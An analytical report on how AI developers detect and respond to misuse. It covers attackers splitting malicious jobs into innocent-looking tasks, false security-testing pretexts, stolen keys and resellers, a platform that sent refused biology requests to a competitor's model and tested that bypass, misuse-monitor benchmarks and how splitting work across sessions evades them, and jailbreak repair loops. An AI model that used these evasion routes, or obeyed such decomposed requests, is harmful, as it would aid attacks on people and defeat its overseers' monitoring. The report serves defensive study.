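A chatbot will probably refuse an open request to break into a ministry, so hackers ask for smaller things. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the agent, so each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. This deception worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity.

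Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building spyware, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards were less consistent when he broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those of any role-play app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving its users and charging them for messages.

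Some simple arithmetic shows why the pattern across requests is so much more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one scammer for every 10,000 honest users, and that a request for a love letter is twice as likely to come from any given scammer as from any given honest user. If each request counts as independent evidence, the odds that an account belongs to a scammer after $n$ such requests are

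$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2^n$$

One request raises the odds that an account belongs to a scammer to 2 to 10,000, which hardly justifies investigating it. Ten requests raise the odds to about 1 to 10, and twenty to about 100 to 1. But if the scammer splits the twenty requests evenly among four accounts, the odds for each account reach only about 1 to 300. The developer has to link the accounts to combine the evidence.

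A novelist who wants one love letter may well want twenty, so real requests are not independent and evidence builds more slowly than this. But offenders leave more distinctive traces than love letters. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but his program always asked for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic now looks for that kind of pattern in case he opens new accounts.

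### Break-ins take hours and campaigns take weeks

The September 2026 report gives the length of several hacking operations, or of steps within them.

| What the attackers did | Time |
|---|---|
| Attacked European political parties and media using stolen API keys | About a month |
| Used one victim's stolen API key to attack other organisations | About three weeks |
| Tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies | About four days |
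| Stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| Went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About three hours |

Anthropic mostly reports how long an activity lasted, without saying when it first noticed or how soon it acted, so these durations are not quite exposure times.

Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the total exposure time is unknown. In Anthropic's examples, the agent took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in a target's systems, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. The human operators spent a few minutes reviewing each step. At that pace, an attacker whose account survived for the full ten days could have repeated both steps at least 24 times, though Anthropic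 confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

A long campaign consists of many short break-ins, so detection within days can limit the number of victims. Saving an organisation already under attack takes detection within hours. The hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month got into at least 14 of 42 targets, about one every two days. If the break-ins came at an even pace, shutting him out permanently after ten days would have spared about nine of the 14. But once he was inside an organisation, its data could be gone within hours, and a developer that took even a day to notice would have been too late for that victim.

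Averaging these durations would not show how long AI misuse typically runs. Anthropic calls its cases the "most notable and novel" it has identified and says they aren't typical misuse. Misuse that a classifier stops on the first day is unlikely to become a case study, which skews the published cases toward slow detection. Misuse that nobody has noticed is also missing, and some of it may have run for much longer. Researchers could compare different companies' lists of phishing sites to see what each had missed, but nobody has published a comparable check for AI misuse.

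### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scored its risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second.

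About two thirds of the 832 users in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) wanted help writing malware, which is work done before an attack. Only 54 used Claude to move through a network they had already entered, and they had higher risk scores on average. The number of techniques a user tried was a poor guide to risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 and the most skilled about 20. The Chinese espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. The group differed from them in having software that chained the steps together. A monitor that looks for users trying unusually many techniques could therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

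The rise from 33 to 56 percent is harder to interpret, because the sample includes only accounts that the company caught and had enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but in principle it could explain all of it. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk offenders in each half of the year. If the company catches a fifth of each group in the first half, a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it then catches half of the higher-risk group and a fifth of the low-risk group, that share rises to 56 percent, even though the mix of offenders has not changed.

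Guru and colleagues also report that requests for help finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent in the second half, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6 percent. That fits their view that attackers are using AI later in their operations, but the same shift would appear if the company had become better at spotting activity inside networks. The scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, and the sample cannot show how many similar accounts the company missed.

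### Influence operations, where the developer sees only part

Covert propaganda usually builds its audience over months, so a late ban can still be worthwhile. A developer may see the operation before the public does, because propagandists use the model to plan and write before they post. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients. The company says it stopped the operation early, before it found a real audience, but by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

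OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports bans on ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website dates from February 2025, and OpenAI announced the bans in August 2026, eighteen months later. OpenAI doesn't say when the operators began using ChatGPT, so the misuse may have been much shorter than the campaign.

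The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and comments. The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. Most of the posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI traced the posts back to the institute and so uncovered a larger operation from a minor use of AI. But closing the accounts did not remove the website or the channels.

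OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two more campaigns. In one, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far propaganda spreads, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Burke Institute campaign only just reached Category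 3. In the other campaign, Iranians invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The Russian case is a good argument for monitoring as well as blocking. A filter would have had little reason to refuse help with a progress report, and a refusal would barely have slowed the campaign, since people wrote much of its material. OpenAI learned from the reports about activity that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). But some of what it learned came from the operators' boasts to their superior, who had an interest in hearing of success.

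### How well monitors perform in tests

To measure what share of misuse a monitor catches, which case studies cannot show, researchers need test conversations that they already know are harmful or harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, created about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some of them, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. The monitor, usually another language model, reads the transcript as it unfolds and rates how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10. It raises an alarm when the rating reaches a threshold.

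Pramod and colleagues capped false alarms at 10 percent of the harmless transcripts, because someone has to review each one. Under that cap, most monitors caught between 78 and 96 percent of the split tasks. A monitor that read each of the agent's messages separately caught 78 percent, while one that read the whole conversation up to that point caught 96 percent. This is direct evidence that the pattern across messages reveals more than a single message does.

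The monitors were much worse at timing. The researchers define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 would be too late. The monitors placed their first alarm inside the window in only 14 to 50 percent of the split tasks. Most of the other first alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm.

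An early alarm is better for the victim than a late one, so the timing scores understate how much harm the monitors could prevent. But innocent people take the same preparatory steps. A developer that acts on early alarms will interrupt some of these people, and one that waits for stronger evidence loses some of the time it had to prevent the harm. The monitors also often raised the alarm when the agent was about to refuse, so no harm would have followed.

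A developer with millions of conversations a day also could not have people review 10 percent of them. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches 94 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest raises about 106 false alarms for each real one. The developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging and miss more misuse, or have a second program sort the alarms before people read them.

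The test was probably easier than real monitoring in other ways too. One language model wrote all the agents' messages, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it. Their split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 benchmark whose creators found that monitors do worse when the user mixes unrelated harmless requests with the harmful ones. Real offenders also spread their work over several sessions and accounts, and a monitor that reads one conversation at a time cannot connect the pieces.

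Commercial monitoring products did poorly in BELLS, an independent evaluation from 2025. Some specialised products missed harmful questions even when the user asked them openly. Asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked better. The products tested are more than a year old, so the result is better evidence about the limits of narrow filters than about the monitoring developers use today.

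### What the developer cannot see

Monitoring by account assumes that each account belongs to one person, which is false when keys are stolen. Members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for ransom, took AI keys from the companies they broke into and used those keys to run further attacks. Resellers cause the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic found one account that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used it to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The account's history would make little sense to an investigator who read it as one person's work.

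Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Companies want this to protect trade secrets and their clients' privacy. A classifier can still screen a request as it arrives, but investigators have no history to search afterwards. The covert platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its customers' requests. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some data retention and checks on who the user is.

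Offenders also split their work across different developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly finds people using several AI models, including a likely Russian operation that had ChatGPT write instructions apparently meant for another company's video generator. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models to create pictures and suggest replies to its human workers. Each developer saw only part of the activity, and that part may have looked harmless on its own.

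Developers cannot see misuse once it moves to the offender's own computers, whether it relies on an open-weight model or on ordinary software that a chatbot helped write. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks and can produce a dossier on any number without a court order. The finished system runs on local AI models inside the country. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped him from using Claude to develop the system further, but the system remained in place.

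## What banned AI users do next

Researchers could follow the members of banned Reddit forums because those members kept posting in public. Someone who loses an AI account leaves no public trail, so most of the evidence comes from the developers that issue the bans and from people who study the trade in replacement accounts.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page, last updated in July 2026. That is almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

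| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Misuse may not have grown eightfold, because Anthropic may have become better at finding violations and has widened its stated grounds for a ban. Anthropic listed only its usage policy in its report for late 2024 and on its August 2025 page, then added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries on its January 2026 page. It doesn't say how many bans fall under each.

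The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of banned people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Operators who replace their closed accounts can be banned again, so the total rises when bans fail to keep people out. Suppose that 1,000 operators each run 100 accounts, and that Anthropic closes all of them every ten days. If the operators always replace them, Anthropic would issue about 1.8 million bans in half a year without reducing the number of operators.

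The reversals show that at least 42,000 of the bans, or about 0.4 percent, were mistakes. The true number is probably higher, because some wrongly banned people don't appeal and Anthropic may reject some valid appeals. The percentage also looks low because the total includes mass-produced accounts, whose owners have little reason to appeal when opening a new account is easier. If 10 million of the bans were of such accounts, the reversals would amount to 3 percent of the remaining 1.4 million. Applying the 11 percent success rate of appeals to all the bans would give 1.2 million mistakes, but this would overstate the number because innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones.

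That success rate rose from 3 percent to 11 percent. The rise suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, although more lenient reviewers would also have raised the rate.

### A platform for virologists

The best-documented case of users returning is the covert platform that Anthropic found after its classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application. Many of the platform's customers were virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. It sent their requests through computers in the United States to hide the requests' origin. Its developers also used Claude to help build the software, through resellers and accounts under false identities. They knew that Claude's refusals bothered the scientists, so they added a fallback that passed refused requests to a competitor's model.

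In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform. It worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic, and informed the other affected developers and government authorities. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention agreements.

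After the ban, the operator improved how the platform handled refusals. Before releasing a new version, the developers tested it with biology requests that Claude normally refuses, and the version failed if any request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the job as fixing excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function, and Anthropic concluded from these documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and similar research can lead to better vaccines.

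Few bans come with this much support from other companies and governments, and the operator still lost access for only days. Suppose each ban keeps the operator away for four days and Anthropic needs a month to find each new set of accounts. Under the earlier formula for returning offenders, the operator would have access 88 percent of the time.

### Alibaba's second pool

According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used two main pools of accounts to collect Claude's answers and reasoning for training Alibaba's Qwen models. The first pool contained nearly 5,000 accounts, set up with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned the first pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second, which was already in place. Some of the operators'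 accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the companies were buying access from the same proxy services.

At its peak, the campaign sent Claude almost 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic counted 151 million requests between May and July 2026. It doesn't say when it closed the first pool of accounts or how far traffic fell afterwards, so outsiders can't tell how much the ban achieved. They also have to trust the attribution to Alibaba, which comes from Anthropic, a competitor.

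Operators who keep a spare pool of accounts can return after a ban as soon as they redirect their traffic to it. They are therefore active nearly all the time, however quickly the developer closes each pool. Faster detection helps only if the developer bans accounts faster than the operators can replace them, or finds both pools together.

### Who supplies the next account

Most people who want a new account don't have to build their own pool. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market in what Chinese developers call transfer stations. These servers outside China forward a customer's request to Anthropic as if it were their own and send back the answer. The customer changes one address in their software and pays through WeChat or Alipay, often as little as a tenth of the official price.

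Different businesses handle different stages. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others rent out foreign phone numbers for the sign-up check, and technicians study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The transfer station buys from these suppliers and replaces accounts before Anthropic flags them. It sells to developers, companies, and smaller resellers who repackage the access. Few participants run more than one or two of these businesses, so a ban that ruins one station leaves its suppliers and customers in place. Qian writes that the suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

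Resellers keep prices low partly by exploiting Anthropic's own offers. They collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, misuse educational and corporate discounts, or divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Some use stolen payment cards. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that resellers also send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. They rely on free software, which also has legitimate uses, to spread requests over many keys, so losing one key need not interrupt the service.

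Most of the demand for these stations is probably harmless. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market to researchers and students who live in unsupported countries or can't afford the official price, and Qian's customers include professors, programmers and hobbyists. But people whom Anthropic has banned for misuse can use the stations too, and Anthropic sees the station's address instead of theirs.

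Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now links this trade to attacks. Three officials describe a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they attribute the attacks' low cost to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". They don't say how much each contributes. If most of the attackers use open models, closing every reseller would change little. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

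Resold access has drawbacks for the buyer. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relay services that advertised GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They sent each relay factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, since the sample was small and not random. An altered instruction, rather than a cheaper model, could also explain the different answers. Five relays also reported thousands more input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than the official service did for identical requests.

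A relay's operator can also read and keep everything that passes through it. Qian reports that Chinese developers warn each other about blackmail based on leaked conversations. That risk should worry criminals more than students. These drawbacks make returning through a relay less attractive, but probably not to a romance scammer who only needs plausible love letters.

### When it pays to come back

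A banned user who cares about money will return as long as the new account brings in more than it costs. Let $v$ be the value of access per day, $E$ the exposure time before the next ban, and $C$ the cost of a new identity with everything needed to open an account. Return pays while

$$v \times E > C$$

In a made-up example, a user gains $5 a day from the model and pays $20 for each new identity. If the developer takes ten days to remove the account, the user gains $50 and makes a $30 profit. If removal takes three days, the user gains $15 and loses $5 on every return. The break-even point is the cost of an identity divided by the daily gain, $C/v$, which is four days here. The developer could also make returning unprofitable by raising the cost of an identity above $50 while still taking ten days to remove accounts.

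Faster detection can also deter banned users from returning, a benefit that the formula for time active does not include. Under that formula, harm falls gradually as detection time drops from ten days to three. But once detection time drops below the break-even point, the user has no financial reason to return. If detection time dropped only to five days, returning would still be profitable.

Throwaway phone numbers for sign-up checks typically cost less than 30 US cents each, the Jerusalem Post reports. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped collect the data, calls that price "absolutely trivial". If a phone number were the only cost of a new account, the developer would have to remove a $5-a-day user within about an hour and a half. Real people's biometric data costs more. On the black market around Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes, iris scans sold for under $30, according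 to Qian. An identity bought for $30 would move the break-even point to six days.

| Cost of a new identity | Break-even for a user who gains $5 a day | Break-even for a user who gains $500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 86 minutes | 52 seconds |
| $20 | 4 days | 58 minutes |
| $30 | 6 days | 86 minutes |
| $1,000 | 200 days | 2 days |

Small offenders are much easier to discourage than profitable ones. If ChatGPT added even $500 a day to the takings of a fake dating agency in Indonesia, a $30 identity for a new account would pay for itself in less than a day. This financial calculation doesn't apply to people with other motives, such as a state that wants a research programme to continue.

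Resellers weaken the deterrent further by splitting the cost of an account among customers. If twenty customers share a $20 account, each pays $1, and the break-even point for a $5-a-day user falls from four days to about five hours. Heavier traffic may lead the developer to the account sooner, but the reseller bears that risk, and customers may not notice when the reseller loses an account. Wu and colleagues recruited most of their relays from services that accept an initial deposit of $15 or less, so a banned user may be able to start again for about that much without creating an identity.

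The calculation also assumes that a banned user who doesn't return stops misusing AI. Suppose a free open-weight model would give the same user $3 a day. A new account then adds only $2 a day, so returning is worthwhile only if the account survives more than ten days. The developer can keep this user out more easily, but the misuse continues on the open-weight model.

### Raising the price of return

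Identity verification raises $C$ directly. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, and Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves early versions of the rules. The company asks only some users to verify, for instance when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Those users must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs don't count. Organisations must also supply a registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

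People get around the identity check with forged documents and deepfaked faces, or by paying real people to pass it for them. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit these people. A buyer can later reuse the recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

Selective checks also leave gaps. The operator of the virology platform registered new subscriptions after verification began, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it asked those accounts for documents. Qian mentions using Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without ever being asked for documents. Checking everyone would close that gap but burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Phone checks give some idea of how document checks might affect the price of fake accounts. A University of Cambridge index shows that fake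 phone verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia, partly because of photo-ID rules, and almost as cheap in the United States and Britain as in Russia.

Attribution can make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and close them together, so that the operator has no accounts left to use. It looks for shared payment methods, related internet addresses and synchronised traffic. In one case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, a Chinese developer. This approach is weaker when Anthropic misses some of the accounts. In the Alibaba case, the operators still had a second pool of accounts to use after Anthropic closed the first. Large account networks also serve unrelated customers, so closing one because a competitor used it to copy Claude cuts them off too. Some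 of them may have believed they were buying from a legitimate service.

Developers can make it harder for a banned user to move to another company by sharing information about them. Anthropic told the other laboratories whose models the Chinese dating studio had used, and it passes technical details of proxy networks to cloud providers. When every developer refuses an identity, its owner needs a new one more often. This helps little against someone with many identities, and the virology platform recovered even though Anthropic had alerted the other companies. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so a user whom one developer wrongly bans could lose access to all of them, with no obvious place to appeal.

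Legal action could hurt an operator far more than losing an account. But many of the resellers are in China, where they already break the rules on registering AI services. Qian reports that most escape punishment, although the risk grows with the size of the business, and sees little sign that the Chinese government wants to cut its developers off from American models. American authorities have more reason to act but less power over resellers in China. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo about Chinese entities that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, but a memo is not legal action. The virology case would be difficult to prosecute even with full cooperation, since the customers were working scientists and much of what they asked for was legitimate.

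### Privacy and people banned by mistake

Verification requires honest users to hand over sensitive documents because of other people's misuse. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some users feared the company might store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the documents or use them for marketing. Persona, which performs the checks, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic will disclose verification data when a valid legal process requires it. Users who discuss their health or politics with a chatbot may reasonably object to a record that could connect those conversations to their passports. Some people also have no acceptable document.

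Wrongful bans do more damage as people rely more on the service. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, collects complaints from developers. One paid for Anthropic's expensive Max plan and lost access without warning on 3 October. Anthropic rejected the appeal without citing a specific rule, then responded to a second appeal by saying the decision was final. A programming team lost two weeks of work, and another user reported being banned fifteen minutes after registering, before sending any messages.

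These reports come only from the banned users, some of whom may have been using Claude from a country where Anthropic forbids it. A ban within fifteen minutes could even be a success if the account came from a known proxy network. The complaint about missing explanations is fairer. Until at least June 2026, Anthropic's verification page listed four reasons it might ban someone after a check, including an account created in an unsupported location and a user under 18. The current version lists only repeated violations of its policies or terms. A developer has some reason to be vague, because a precise explanation helps offenders learn what to avoid next time, but an innocent user can't rebut an accusation without knowing what it is.

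The regional rules exclude many people who pose no danger. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These users break the company's rules simply by using its services, so their bans don't count as mistakes even when their work is harmless.

Stronger identity checks would also make mistaken bans harder to recover from. At present, an innocent person who loses an account can often open another, just as an offender can. If the developer ties each ban to a passport and shares the ban with its competitors, an offender would have to buy a new identity to regain access, while an innocent person would have to rely entirely on an appeal.

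## Repairing safeguards after an attack has been seen

A developer can fix the weakness in its safeguards instead of removing a user or an output. Blocking a jailbreak stops it from working for everyone who has learned it, including a banned offender, who may be back within minutes on a new account. Attackers then look for another jailbreak, so repair is most useful when the developer is quick and new jailbreaks are hard to find.

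### The rapid-response loop

To repair a safeguard, a developer starts with a few conversations in which a jailbreak worked. A classifier trained only on those might learn little more than their wording, so the developer has a language model write hundreds of prompts that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. The developer trains the classifier on these and on ordinary harmless requests, checks how many harmless requests the new version blocks, and deploys it if that number is low enough.

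In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this loop because researchers kept publishing defences that others broke within hours. They built a benchmark from six known kinds of jailbreak and ran them against three language models, each with a program that screened incoming requests. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each kind and generated up to 1,000 imitations. The researchers compared five ways of using the examples by measuring how often the same kinds of jailbreak still worked on new harmful requests, both in their familiar form and in an altered one, such as a different cipher.

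| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the screening program further on the imitations | Best against both familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match the wording of attacks | Strong against familiar attacks, much weaker against altered ones |
| Similarity model | A simple statistical model sorts prompts by a numerical summary of each | Also much weaker against altered attacks |
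| Examples in the prompt | Shows the screening program the five most similar known attacks | Lost less than text patterns did when attacks were altered |
| Defensive text | Adds a protective instruction to the user's request | Gained little from extra imitations |

After training on one example of each kind of jailbreak, the classifier cut the success rate of attacks more than 240-fold in their familiar form and more than 15-fold in their altered form. Much of this improvement came from the imitations. Averaged across both tests, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time when the defender used no imitations and about 1.3 percent when the defender used 1,000 per jailbreak. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the harmless requests used to train and test it came from the same collection, so the increase would probably be larger on other requests.

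Even the altered attacks belonged to kinds the defender had already seen, so the 15-fold figure doesn't apply to a new kind of jailbreak. The altered versions were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the repaired system and adapt. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the repair works might design an attack around it.

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose an altered jailbreak worked 30 percent of the time before the repair and works 2 percent of the time after it. If each attempt is independent, the attacker now needs 50 attempts on average instead of three or four. A program can make 50 attempts in minutes, but 49 failures give the developer's monitors many chances to detect the attacker.

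In the benchmark, the defender starts with a successful jailbreak to learn from. In practice, someone has to find the jailbreak first, and Peng and colleagues say that repair helps only if the developer finds it before malicious users exploit it. Discovery is the weakest step in this process, because some misuse has gone unnoticed for a long time.

### Repairs in practice

Anthropic adopted the method for classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test that used about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version. Anthropic trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half of the prompts and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because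 people had changed their methods over time, though none of them was responding to the repaired classifier. The repair also led the classifier to block more of the harmless questions in a set on advanced biology, 21.5 percent compared with 17.9 percent before.

Developers have published few repair times. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives one for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer.

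| Repair | Published time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trains a new classifier | 30–40 minutes |
| Anthropic tests it | 1–2 hours |
| Anthropic puts it into service | Days in some cases |
| Anthropic adjusts its classifiers to resolve a vulnerability | Often 1–10 days |
| Anthropic develops a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |
| OpenAI fixes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day |

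OpenAI took one day to repair flaws that could have let an attacker hijack another person's session. Those flaws were partly conventional software bugs, so the repair time is not a good guide to how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed.

In 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a dangerous field, would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By the earlier formula for returning offenders, a developer that takes five days to notice and repair each jailbreak stays within one day in five only if the next one appears at least 20 days after the repair. At the rates Anthropic expected, someone who needs help throughout a two-month weapons project would have a working jailbreak for about six to twelve days. Someone who needs only an afternoon of help could wait for one of those days, and Anthropic concedes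 that its approach offers less protection against threats that need little guidance.

Developers pay people to report jailbreaks so that they hear about them early. Anthropic's rewards in 2025 ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also hires companies to watch forums and black markets. For Fable 5, it began to require 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study attacks. This closes the gap left by zero data retention, but somewhat weakens privacy and, by Anthropic's account, its relations with customers.

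Outsiders who find a jailbreak can have trouble reporting it. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading companies offered any concrete way to do so. Gleave complains that even when there is a way to report a jailbreak, the companies dispute how serious it is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

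Government testers have worked more closely with developers. From May to August 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards while OpenAI repaired them. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen reports. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker during the search. AISI could continue only because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts.

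Testers have continued to find jailbreaks in new models. In April 2026 AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI promises to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks as people report them, and describes using more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for them automatically. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to GPT-5.6's launch, according to the security vendor Penligent.

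### The suspension of Fable 5

The most prominent repair so far was made while the model was switched off. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

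The Commerce Department's order followed on 12 June and required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

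Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier the company trained, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker.

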